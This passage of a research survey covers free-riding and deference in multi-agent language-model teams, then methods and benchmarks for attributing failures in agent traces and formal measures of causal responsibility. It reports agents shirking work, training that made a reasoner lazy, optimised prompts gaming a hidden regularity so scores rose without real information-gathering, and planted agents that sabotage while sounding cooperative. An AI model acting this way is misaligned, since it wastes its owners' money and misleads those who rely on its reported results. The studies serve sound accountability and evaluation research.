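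The prompt also set the models' private payoff as their objective. Sol was therefore following its instructions when it refused to help at a loss, which is weak evidence that it would shirk without them. Owners who tell their agents to maximise the owner's income should probably expect similar behaviour.

### The same models in the full game

In the full game, where real models played every part, Fable 5 did the opposite. It queried less than any of the other four.

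| Model | Queried | Received a correct warning and used it | Team success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 88.9% | 77.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.1% | 51.1% | 22.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44.4% | 44.4% | 20.0% |
| Fable 5 | 26.7% | 2.2% | 0% |

Fable 5 queried 55.6% of the time when queries were free, 5.6% when they cost 0.15, and never when they cost 0.40. Its teams failed at every cost. Malenfant concludes that Fable 5 responds to cost in its first move, but finds no evidence that it weighs the payoffs accurately or completes the chain from query to decision. This does not explain the reversal, but one possible explanation is that the controlled version displayed both payoffs and made the harm to the partner certain, while in the full game the model had to work out that its silence would do harm. Fable 5 also gave validly formatted answers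 at every stage only about half the time, so some of its teams' failures may have had nothing to do with willingness to help. The controlled test alone would have led a buyer to expect a very generous team member.

Querying is riskier in larger teams, because everyone loses the team reward if one warning is missing. In a team of ten, querying is worthwhile for an agent only if each of the others has at least about a 98.8% chance of querying. Opus queried 90% of the time in teams of two but 14.7% in teams of ten, and none of the teams of ten succeeded. A large team can fail often even when nearly all its members contribute. Sol queried 96% of the time in teams of ten, but only 68.9% of those teams succeeded, which is close to the rate expected if each agent independently queried 96% of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%).

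### Public-goods games

Economists usually study free-riding with public-goods games, in which players decide how much of their own money to put into a shared pot. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play one for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group, so in a group of seven, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. Agents could also join a group whose members received 20 extra tokens for rewarding or punishing one another. In that group, each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed all their tokens and 40 if no one contributed.

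Four ordinary language models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Models trained to reason at length before answering contributed less. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and free-rode 69% of the time, and o1-preview contributed 9.2 and free-rode 51% of the time. The researchers suggest that reasoning led models towards individually rational strategies. But o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high, so more reasoning did not always mean less cooperation.

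Those models are now old, and recent results suggest the opposite. People typically contribute less as such games go on, but in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one of eleven models did. Seven ended up contributing more than at the start, and three the same amount. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested five models in a collective-risk game, in which players pay into a fund to avert a shared loss. No model stopped contributing, even when scripted partners made every contribution a loss, and two continued after the outcome was settled.

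Such models look generous, but part of their effort is wasted. On a paid job, an agent that keeps working after its work can no longer help wastes its owner's money. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, caution that games with explicit payoffs may prompt models to repeat strategies from their training data. Few jobs have explicit payoffs, so behaviour in these games may not carry over well to them.

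### Team success without contribution

Developers can try to improve a weak team by rewriting its instructions. Malenfant did this with GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its own attempts and their scores and proposes better prompts. Muse Spark's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but its query rate, which is how often agents paid for information, fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

By design, the most valuable option was always the unsafe one. No agent could learn this from a single game, but it was apparent from the scores of many games. All three optimised prompts for Muse Spark contained the same rule to avoid the most valuable option and take the next one.

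Malenfant then kept the prompts fixed and changed the hidden regularity. Team success fell to 12.5% when an option's value no longer predicted whether it was safe, and to zero when the least valuable option was the unsafe one. With its original instructions, Muse Spark succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of games under these two changes, respectively.

Opus also reached 100% with each of three optimised prompts, though it queried every time with one and almost never with the other two. Only the prompt that made it query every time kept working when the regularity changed. Team success alone could not show whether all the agents had paid for information or none had. Similarly, D could produce this year's figures by extending last year's trend, and clients would have no complaint until the market changed direction.

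### Crediting the query that made a difference

Malenfant's alternative is CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer), which also searches for better prompts but scores them differently.

1. It makes four versions of each two-agent game. They look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on visible values can solve all four.
2. In each version, it replays the game once with an agent's query and again with each valid answer to the agent's own question, and lets the later stages play out.
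3. It subtracts the best score without the query from the score with it. The difference takes account of the query's cost and the reward the agent gave up.
4. It gives credit only if the agent queries in all four versions. The credit is the smallest of the four differences, or zero if that is negative.

In symbols, for an agent that always queries,

credit = max{0, minₕ [R(query, h) − maxₐ R(a, h)]},

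where h is the version, a is an answer to the agent's own question, and R is the game score averaged over the agents.

The rule is strict enough to deny an agent credit for a query that raises the team's score in some versions. When both agents query and use the warnings correctly, the score is 0.55. If one answers its own question instead and its partner then chooses wrongly, the score is 0.20, so the query added 0.35. But if the partner guesses correctly without a warning, the score is 0.775, so the query lowered the score by 0.225. The smallest difference is negative, so the agent gets no credit. All three prompts that CREDIT selected for Opus had this profile. CREDIT also scores prompts for valid messages and correct use of warnings, and those scores were high enough to end the search. The success with Opus is therefore not good evidence for the causal formula by itself.

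With CREDIT's prompts, Muse Spark and Opus queried and succeeded in every game, whatever the hidden regularity. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B, for example, reached 42.2% team success under the original regularity, compared with 2.9% with GEPA's prompts.

Even then, queries did not always improve the result. When the least valuable option is the unsafe one, an agent that simply takes the most valuable option is already right, so a warning changes nothing. Opus continued to query every time, but the proportion of its queries that improved the result fell from 100% under the original regularity to 25% and then 0% under the two changes. An owner who paid for each query would also have paid for those that did not improve the result.

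### Agents that training made lazy

Developers can also create a free-rider by accident. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a system in which a planner and a reasoner take turns on a mathematics problem. Both are the same model with different instructions, and during training every turn receives credit based on the final answer. After training, the reasoner often left its turn blank or just repeated what the planner had written.

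To measure the decline, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one turn and compared its predictions for the next turn with and without the block. If the predictions hardly changed, the turn had little influence. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but afterwards the reasoner had much less than the planner. The pair's score on MATH500 fell slightly, from 75.0 to 74.4. Instructing the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6 and narrowed the gap in influence, but did not close it.

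The reasoner had no costs or income of its own, so payoffs cannot explain its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues traced it to a term in the training formula that divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. If one attempt reaches the right answer in two turns and another in four, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the first attempt and 1/4 in the second. Training then reinforces the shorter attempt more strongly, unless the longer attempt's turns produce updates at least twice as large before the division. Early in training, attempts with a lazy reasoner had fewer turns, so training favoured laziness.

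They add that when both attempts fail, the shorter one receives a smaller penalty. But their formula divides by the number of turns, so a shorter attempt should receive a larger penalty, just as it receives a larger reward when it succeeds. The bias should therefore favour short successes but not short failures. Their explanation still holds for problems that the pair usually solves.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy has three parts. They first removed the division, which helped but was not enough. They then rewarded turns that influenced the next one, averaging over similar turns from other attempts so that one lucky phrasing would not count too much. Finally, they rewarded the reasoner for discarding its earlier work and starting again when that was useful. The score rose to 78.4. They call the influence measure "Shapley-inspired", but it averages over similar turns, whereas training rewards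 based on Shapley values average over groups of agents.

However, a message can have a lot of influence without being valuable, as when D sends a wrong figure and L bases its recommendation on it. Rewarding influence discourages empty turns, but something else has to check whether the agent's contribution was right.

### Deferring to peers

An agent may also do its share of the work and then discard the result. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) asked three models to find an identifier by linking three facts scattered among log entries. The prompt always included a wrong identifier as a preliminary guess. In some runs it named one or more AI auditors who would review the answer, and when there were at least two, it said they had all agreed on the wrong identifier. The auditors were only names in the prompt. Shehata and Li ran each model on 300 background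 texts with each of 25 combinations of auditors, for a total of 22,500 runs.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong identifier. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lowest accuracy was 0.59. On texts from SWE-bench, a collection of software problems, GPT-5.4 was always right without auditors, but its accuracy was 0.23 with two auditors.

Shehata and Li call this loafing, after the tendency of people to put in less effort in larger groups, but most of their results fit deference better. In eight of the nine combinations of model and text collection, adding one auditor with no stated opinion changed accuracy by at most 0.04. The large drops came when the auditors agreed on a wrong answer. Accuracy also did not keep falling as the number of auditors grew. GPT-5.4's rose from 0.23 with two auditors to 0.37 with five. With five auditors, its written reasoning still scored 3.56 out of 5 for citing the relevant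 facts, so it often seems to have found the evidence and then given the auditors' answer. But its score with no auditors was 4.94, so it may also have done somewhat less work.

The experiment was designed so that the auditors were always wrong. On most jobs, agreement among competent reviewers is some evidence that they are right. The risk of following peers into an error is greater when they share a source. If A copies D's wrong market figure, L sees two agents that agree and may print their figure even though its own search found the right one. L's owner could reduce that risk by having L record its own figure before reading theirs.

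### Noticing and correcting a bad member

Teammates can sometimes limit the damage from a bad member. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) tested this in a simulated kitchen where four copies of GPT-5.4 mini had three minutes to cook as many soups as possible. In most of the 720 episodes, hidden instructions made one agent misbehave in one of three ways about 30% of the time, while always sounding cooperative in the team's chat. The last two columns give the percentage of episodes in which a teammate blamed the right agent, and the percentage in which a single message both blamed that agent and described the problem.

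| Bad member | Behaviour | Blamed | Blamed, with the problem described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reneger | Promises one task and does another | 90% | 61% |
| Misallocator | Takes over its teammates' tasks | 88% | 54% |
| Disruptor | Leaves ingredients on out-of-the-way tables | 97% | 31% |

Teams blamed the Disruptor most often and recovered from it least. Its effects appeared several steps after the cause, as a missing ingredient. In 64 of 90 episodes, teammates repeated the same request to it without adding new information. Teams recovered best from the Reneger, often because the agent that noticed the problem took over the task. The bad member's instructions never changed, so teams could recover only by working around it.

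Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on blaming the agent and diagnosing the problem in the same message. But they compared three different faults, and a fault that is easy to describe may also be easy to work around. Still, the results show that blaming the right agent is not enough for recovery.

Heo and colleagues also told the healthy agents to identify and directly confront whichever agent was causing a breakdown. With a Disruptor on the team, output rose from 2.7 soups to 4.8. In teams with no bad member, it fell from 8.0 to 5.0 because agents blamed each other for ordinary delays and interrupted each other to complain. If Disruptors were the only kind of bad member, the stricter instructions would raise average output only if more than about 59% of teams had one. They recommend that agents step in only when measures of the team's progress, such as its output over time,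 show that something is wrong.

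## Naming the failing agent by reading the record

In the kitchen experiment, teammates had to find the bad member while the work was still going on. Someone investigating a failed job can read the whole trace, but experts in one project needed about 14 minutes for an 8-step trace and 31 minutes for a 33-step one. Automated failure attribution has a language model read the trace and name the agent and the step at fault.

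### Decisive errors and the earliest step

Much of the research uses Who&When, a dataset from 2025 with 184 failed jobs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each job, human experts named the responsible agent and the step of its decisive error, a mistake whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. For a trace τ, let Z(τ) be 1 if the job failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ[i, t] be the trace that would have followed if agent i had acted correctly at step t. The decisive errors are then

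C(τ) = {(i, t) : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ[i, t]) = 0}.

If C(τ) contains several pairs, the label goes to the one with the smallest t.

Suppose L briefs D at step 1, D sends the wrong market figure at step 2, A repeats it at step 3, and L bases its recommendation on it at step 4. Either a correct figure from D at step 2 or a check by L at step 4 would have prevented the failure. D's wrong figure and L's failure to check it are therefore both decisive errors, and D gets the blame because its error came first.

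The definition relies on a standard of correct action. For example, L could have asked D for two sources at step 1, and someone has to decide whether not asking was a mistake. The definition also implies that there is no decisive error if D and A made separate mistakes that would each have ruined the report, because correcting only one would not have saved it.

*Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that the Who&When labels come from people who read the logs and judged what correcting an error would have done. In principle, though, rerunning the job with the correction would show whether the error was decisive.

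### Three ways to read a trace

The researchers who built Who&When tried three methods.

- All-at-once: the model receives the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- Step-by-step: the model receives one more step at a time and stops when it thinks it has found the error.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the trace contains the error, then repeats this on that half.

The best scores in 2025 were 53.5% for naming the failing agent and 14.2% for naming the failing step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Naming the agent is easier because a team has few agents, but each may act many times.

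### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models on Who&When, which contains 126 mostly short traces from automatically generated teams and 58 longer ones from hand-built systems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each set.

| Model | Agent, short traces | Step, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, long traces |
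|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |

These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long traces. If the sets are that small, Opus 4.8 led Opus 5 on the long traces by one correct answer.

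A low score may reflect a poor prompt more than a weak model. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on all 184 traces. With the all-at-once method, it found the right step in 39.7% of the short traces but in only two of the 58 long ones (3.4%). Two smaller models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, also got two of the long traces right. When Luo and colleagues used their own prompt and gave these two models the full text, step accuracy over the short and long traces together rose from 17.4% to 37.0% for DeepSeek and from 9.8% to 39.1% for GLM.

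### Methods built for the task

CoLFA is designed to show the model only the steps that shaped the result. It works backwards from the final answer, linking two steps if one agent hands work or a result to another, or if the same distinctive number or phrase appears in both. It keeps every step by the agent that wrote the answer, follows the work of the agent just upstream, and includes other agents' steps only if they link directly to these. The model receives the selected steps in detail with a brief outline of the rest, and answers in one call. In the market report, D's wrong figure would link L's recommendation to the message in which D sent that figure.

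Luo and colleagues compared CoLFA with five other methods using Sonnet 5.5. A2P has the model infer a cause, imagine a correction and predict the outcome. CORRECT gives the model patterns from earlier errors. RAFFLES and DeepDebug examine suspicious steps over several rounds. The last column shows the average number of tokens per trace.

| Method | Agent, all traces (%) | Step, short traces (%) | Step, long traces (%) | Tokens |
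|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 65.8 | 39.7 | 3.4 | 12,400 |
| A2P | 66.3 | 50.0 | 29.3 | 13,300 |
| CORRECT | 66.3 | 47.6 | 32.8 | 33,600 |
| RAFFLES | 64.1 | 47.6 | 36.2 | 53,500 |
| DeepDebug | 57.1 | 47.6 | 20.7 | 21,000 |
| CoLFA | 69.6 | 52.4 | 32.8 | 10,700 |

CoLFA found the right step in 46.2% of all traces. RAFFLES was next at 44.0%, only four traces fewer, but it used five times as many tokens. All of these methods were given the correct answer to the original task, which a client who has just received a bad report usually doesn't have.

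More elaborate analysis has not reliably improved results. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a graph of which steps depend on which, then reason about what a correction would have changed. In Luo and colleagues' rerun with the two smaller models, DCFA found the right step in about 37% of traces and used more than 100,000 tokens on each. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its structured method was less accurate at naming the agent on some longer traces, possibly because it looks for particular patterns of failure and misses others.

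*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) picks out unusual steps before a language model reads the trace. It reports average improvements across six methods of 11.2% in identifying the failing agent and 7.7% in identifying the failing step. *AgenTracer* instead trained a small model on failures with known causes, and that model beat much larger models from 2025 by up to 18.18%.

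Failures in long jobs are still difficult to trace. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs that averaged 156 steps, and in half of them at least 48 steps followed the original error. The paper's method, RCTA, retrieves the suspicious steps and the instructions the agent had received, so that the model can judge whether the agent made the error or inherited it. RCTA named the right agent in 51.1% of runs, compared with 40.3% for always naming the agent role most often at fault in each type of task. It named the right step in 24.1% of runs. CoLFA, using a different model, named the right step in 23.6% of the same runs.

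### Planted errors and natural ones

*Who&When Pro* (2026) exactly replays the start of a successful run, injects an error, and lets the agents continue from there. This produced 12,326 failures from 26 benchmarks, covering three modalities. Nobody had to work out the cause of each failure, because the location of the injected error was already known.

But planted errors seem much easier to find than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a simple program, without a language model, that learns from labelled failures which words and word fragments tend to appear in the faulty step. On the 6,257 text traces from Who&When Pro, it found the faulty step 90.9% of the time, and 86.8% of the time when they hid the task descriptions and masked the content words. On natural failures, its accuracy was 37.5% for the short Who&When traces and 27.1% for a dataset called TraceElephant.

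Part of this gap must come from training, since the program learned from thousands of planted errors and only one or two hundred natural ones. But Qwen2.5-14B, a small language model not trained on any of the three datasets, showed a similar gap. It scored 62.3% on the planted errors, 18.3% on the short Who&When traces and 23.9% on TraceElephant. The traces with planted errors were also shorter, at about six steps each compared with nine in the short Who&When set, but that difference is probably too small to explain the rest of the gap. The planted errors themselves therefore seem to be easier to spot.

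A developer can use Who&When Pro to compare methods with little effort, but the methods may not be as accurate on real failures. For example, D's wrong market figure might be worded exactly like a correct one.

### Full and partial traces

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judge that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be reliably attributed from the outputs alone. Their own dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three agent systems and also includes each agent's instructions, the messages it had seen, and the system's design and settings.

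They had a model investigate each failure with different parts of the record removed.

| What the model could see | Agent (%) | Step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66 | 30 |
| No system design or settings | 57 | 23 |
| No inputs to the agents | 56 | 19 |
| Outputs only | 54 | 17 |

Step accuracy is more sensitive to missing records because the same output can be right or wrong depending on the instructions. When D sends last year's market size instead of this year's, D made the mistake if L asked for this year's, but L made it if L asked for last year's. Anyone who sees only D's message cannot tell which happened.

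Even with full traces, early errors in Magentic-One, a system with a lead agent and a fixed team, were hard to find. The model located 52% of errors in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Early planning mistakes often had no visible effect until much later. Withholding the correct answer to the task lowered average accuracy across the three systems from 65.9% to 59.1% for identifying the failing agent and from 30.3% to 26.1% for identifying the failing step.

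Separate firms rarely share records this complete, so the bottom row is the better guide to payment disputes. These disputes raise further problems if the trace no longer shows who wrote what.

#### Different rules for the same failure

TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch an error and missed it, the blame goes to that agent, because the task could still have been saved until then.

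Suppose D sends a wrong figure and L, which agreed to check all data, fails to check it. Under the Who&When rule, D is to blame because its mistake came first. LongRCA Bench also blames D, since it looks for the step that introduced the error and ignores later steps that passed it on. Under the TraceElephant rule, L is to blame. A developer could sensibly fix both agents, but owners who plan to deduct money for failures would have to choose a rule before the job starts.

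### When experts disagree

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have no single correct label. They built MP-Bench, a set of 289 failed runs, and had three experts independently mark every step they thought had contributed to the failure. This took 346 hours of work. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, one expert thought the agents should have searched the web first, while another thought starting with code was acceptable.

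In and colleagues then ran each model three times and ranked the steps by how often the model named each one. They compared this ranking with the experts' using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and gives most weight to the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the short traces and 0.44 on the long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random ranking. They conclude that earlier results understated the models' ability because the tests accepted only one answer.

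That is probably true to some extent. A model gets no credit for naming a step that one expert would accept if the label came from another who disagrees. But the experts marked every step that contributed to the failure, while the task in Who&When is to find the earliest decisive error. Two experts could agree on that error and still mark different later steps, so the 60% figure may exaggerate how much they disagree about it.

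LongRCA Bench provides a closer test because its annotators had to name one agent role and one original step. Pairs of annotators agreed on the role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3%, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. So experts do disagree about the original question. RCTA's 24.1% is measured against final labels that experts had reviewed, so comparing it with agreement between annotators is rough, but it suggests that the method falls short of a human annotator.

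People agree much more on broader questions than on which agent or step caused a failure. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators decided whether a failed software job was the agent's fault or the result of a defective task, such as an unreliable test. Their agreement was 0.929 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On a similar scale, agreement in the first round of labeling for TraceElephant was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

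### Scores without reading the trace

Labels can also make a method look better than it is. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared attribution methods with rules that ignore what the agents did, such as always naming the last step. On three sets of failures from the paper's own collection, SILENT-Bench, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and none of the methods tested did as well.

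The failures came from single agents that handled customer requests for an airline or a shop. A job succeeded if it left the right entries in a database, so a computer could check after each step whether success was still possible. Naagarajan and Streif looked for the first action that made it impossible. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures by a small Llama model. In the other 530, the agent could still have finished the job but stopped, often by handing the customer to a human. They labeled these failures with the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always the last. Among failures with a verified step, always blaming the last step did little better than chance.

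These 530 failures may still contain a decisive error in the Who&When sense, because an agent that gave up could have carried on and might have saved the job. The 66 cases meet a stricter condition, that an action did irreversible damage. The proportion also varies greatly, from none of one model's failures on airline tasks to 87.4% of GPT-4.1's failures on telecom tasks. More than one failure in nine may therefore have an identifiable cause.

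On Who&When, position explains much less. Always naming the first step is right for 15.9% of the short traces, and always naming the last step is right for 12.1% of the long ones. The best original result on the long traces was 8.6%, lower than the last-step rule. Opus 5's step scores of 50.8% and 35.7% are far above both rules, so the model must be getting useful information from the traces. Naagarajan and Streif also checked ten published results for Who&When and found that six clearly beat the best positional rule.

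Their criticism and that of In and colleagues concern opposite errors in scoring. Strict labels can give a low score to a method that reads the record well, while a rule that ignores the record's content can score highly if the labels are predictable. Both criticisms can be correct for different datasets, or even for different traces in one dataset. A score is easiest to interpret alongside the score of the best positional rule and the rate at which experts agree with one another.

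### What small models encode but do not report

Zheng and colleagues suggest that scores may also be low because a model detects the faulty step internally but fails to name it. They tested seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, all far smaller than the leading models. For each step in a trace, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that weights these numbers to predict whether the step is the faulty one.

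The probes beat every prompting method on step accuracy for all seven models. With Qwen 7B, for example, the best prompt found the right step in 14.3% of the short traces and the probe found it in 47.6%. On long traces the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%.

But the probe had an advantage over the prompted model because only the probe learned from labelled failures. It may have learned where faulty steps usually occur or how they are worded. Duan and colleagues' word-counting program, which also learned from labels, reached 37.5% on the short Who&When traces without using a model's activations. The probes scored between 36.5% and 47.6% on what appears to be half of those traces. Much of what the probes found may therefore be detectable from surface features of the text.

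Zheng and colleagues also tried to get what the models had detected into their answers. They looked for attention heads, components that determine which parts of the text a model draws on, that tended to focus on the faulty step. They then used the step those heads focused on to adjust other heads that influence the model's answer. This method, called grafting, improved step accuracy over the best prompt for all seven models on both short and long traces. Qwen 7B rose from 14.3% to 30.2% on the short ones. This is better evidence that the models have some usable information that is missing from their answers, though finding the right heads still required labels. Grafting sometimes made agent accuracy worse. On long traces, Qwen 7B named the right agent 32.1% of the time with grafting, compared with 64.3% with the best prompt.

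The probe results also depend on the Who&When labels being correct. If In and colleagues are right that many labels reflect one expert's view, a probe that predicts them is partly predicting that expert's judgment. And the result may not hold for larger models. GPT-5.6 Terra scores 52.4% on the short traces when simply asked, higher than any of the probes.

### How accurate is accurate enough

A model that often suggests the wrong step can still save a developer time. Suppose the developer needs 5 minutes to check a suggestion, can recognise a wrong one, and then reads the whole trace. A long trace takes 31 minutes to read, so the model saves time on average if it is right more than 5/31, or 16%, of the time. Opus 5 is right 35.7% of the time on long traces, which reduces the average from 31 minutes to 25. A short trace takes 14 minutes to read, so the model has to be right more than 36%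 of the time. Opus 5 is right 50.8% of the time on short traces, which saves about 2 minutes on average.

A short list of suspected steps may save more work than a single guess. The top three suggestions from Duan and colleagues' program included the faulty step in 77.8% of the short Who&When traces. A study by In and colleagues found that combined answers from different companies' models matched the experts' rankings better than answers from repeated runs of one model.

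Docking an agent's pay requires much higher accuracy, because the owner loses money whenever the reader is wrong. Suppose that of 100 failed market reports, L caused 60, D caused 20 and A caused 20, and that when the reader is wrong, it is equally likely to name either of the two agents that didn't cause the failure.

| Reader names the right agent | D docked for its own failures | D docked for others' failures | Share of D's penalties that are wrong |
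|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 13.3 | 13.3 | 50% |
| 82.1% | 16.4 | 7.1 | 30% |
| 97.4% | 19.5 | 1.0 | 5% |

The first two rows use Opus 5's scores on short and long traces. An agent that rarely causes failures suffers most from a reader's mistakes, because it did not cause most of the failures it could be blamed for.

Penalties could still encourage D to be careful even if the reader often blames the wrong agent. If a bad report costs the client 60 and the reader is right two thirds of the time, a penalty of 90 means D's owner would expect to pay 60 for each failure D causes. But the owner would also expect to pay 15 for each failure that someone else caused, however careful D had been. D's share of a successful report is only 19, so its owner would probably demand a higher price or refuse the work.

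An accuracy of 97% may not even be meaningful for many jobs, because annotators of the LongRCA runs agreed on the role only two thirds of the time. Owners could limit penalties to failures where several readers and a human reviewer agree, and treat a model's answer in other cases as a reason to rerun the job. *CARE* (2026) describes a production system for customer-service agents that takes a similar approach when deciding what to retrain. The system replays a failure with one component changed at a time where feasible, and if it still cannot isolate the cause, it records the failure as "multi-cause or unknown".

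## Testing blame by rerunning the job, and dividing it among several agents

Before rerunning a failed job to find its cause, an investigator has to decide what result would settle the question. The usual standard is the but-for test, which says that an act caused a failure if the failure would not have happened without the act. Courts also use this test, with further rules of their own.

### Two bad reports

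Suppose the client loses 60 in each of two versions of the market report.

In the first, D sends a wrong market figure, and L, which had agreed to check all data, doesn't check it. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the loss, so both pass the but-for test.

In the second, D overstates the size of the market and A, working separately, overlooks a large competitor. Either error alone would have led L to the same bad recommendation, so correcting only one would not have saved the report. Neither error passes the test, and the loss appears to have no cause even though two agents made serious mistakes. Lawyers and philosophers call this overdetermination.

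The test can also miss an obvious cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw fails the test because Billy's rock would otherwise have broken the bottle a moment later. Similarly, if L copied a wrong figure from D but would otherwise have used the same figure from A, D's error would fail the test.

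### Causes under changed circumstances

In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed repairing the but-for test by applying it under changed circumstances. They describe a situation with variables and equations. Let D, L and A each be 1 if the corresponding agent made its error and 0 if it didn't, and let F be 1 if the report fails. The equation is F = min(D, L) for the first report and F = max(D, A) for the second.

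An act is then a cause of the failure if it meets three conditions.

1. The act and the failure both happened.
2. Under some setting of the other variables, the failure depends on the act.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. If D's error was enough, D's error together with a typing mistake is not a cause.

In the second report, setting A to 0 makes the failure depend on D's error, so D's error is a cause. By the same argument, A's error is also a cause.

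Condition 2 needs restrictions. Without them, Billy's throw would also count as a cause, because it would have mattered if Suzy had not thrown. Halpern and Pearl tightened the restrictions in 2005, after Hopkins and Pearl published a counterexample to the original version, and Halpern simplified them in 2015. Under the 2015 version, an investigator may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. In the bottle example, Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If that fact stays fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Holding facts fixed in this way cannot make the outcome depend on Billy's throw. In the market report, the corresponding fact is that L did not use A's copy of the figure, which a good trace may show.

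For the second report, the 2015 version instead counts the errors by D and A together as a cause, and each error as only part of it. Halpern considers this an advantage because the definition now distinguishes a failure that needed both errors from one that either error alone would have caused.

The answer still depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the equations also record whether the report failed because of D's error alone, A's alone or both, each error becomes a full cause again. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is right and argues only that a definition can be useful. Owners who expect disputes should therefore agree on the variables as well as the definition.

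### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a number. An act's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the act. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each winning vote was critical, so k is 0 and each voter has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure broadly matches how people assign responsibility.

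In the first market report, k is 0 for both D and L. In the second, one other error has to disappear before D's or A's error matters, so k is 1.

| Method | Both errors needed (D, L) | Either error enough (D, A) |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Both are causes | Neither is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley share | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The last row applies the Shapley formula to the loss, where v(S) is the loss that would have occurred if only the agents in S had made their errors. In the first report, neither error alone causes a loss, but the two together cause a loss of 60. In the second, either error alone causes a loss of 60, and the two together cause the same loss. In both reports, the two agents are interchangeable and their shares must add up to the whole loss, so each share is 30.

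Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to one. If they were used to divide the bill for the first report, D's and L's owners would each pay the full loss of 60. But a developer learns more from the degrees than from the Shapley shares. Two degrees of 1 mean that repairing either agent would have prevented the failure, while two degrees of 1/2 mean that both needed repair. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure in this way to find components whose failure alone would bring down a system.

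The degree can also be the same for agents whose roles differ. Suppose a failure was avoidable only if L had asked for a second source and either D or A had found one. All three agents have a degree of 1/2, because each belongs to a pair that could have prevented the failure, either L and D or L and A. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that this ignores L's presence in both pairs, and proposes a Shapley-based value instead, which gives L two thirds of the responsibility and D and A a sixth each.

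### What an agent could have known

An agent can cause a failure without acting unreasonably. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. But none of the ten knew who had the live bullets when they fired, so Chockler and Halpern assign each a "degree of blame" of 1/10. Blameworthiness is a clearer word for this second quantity, since blame can also mean a share in causing the failure.

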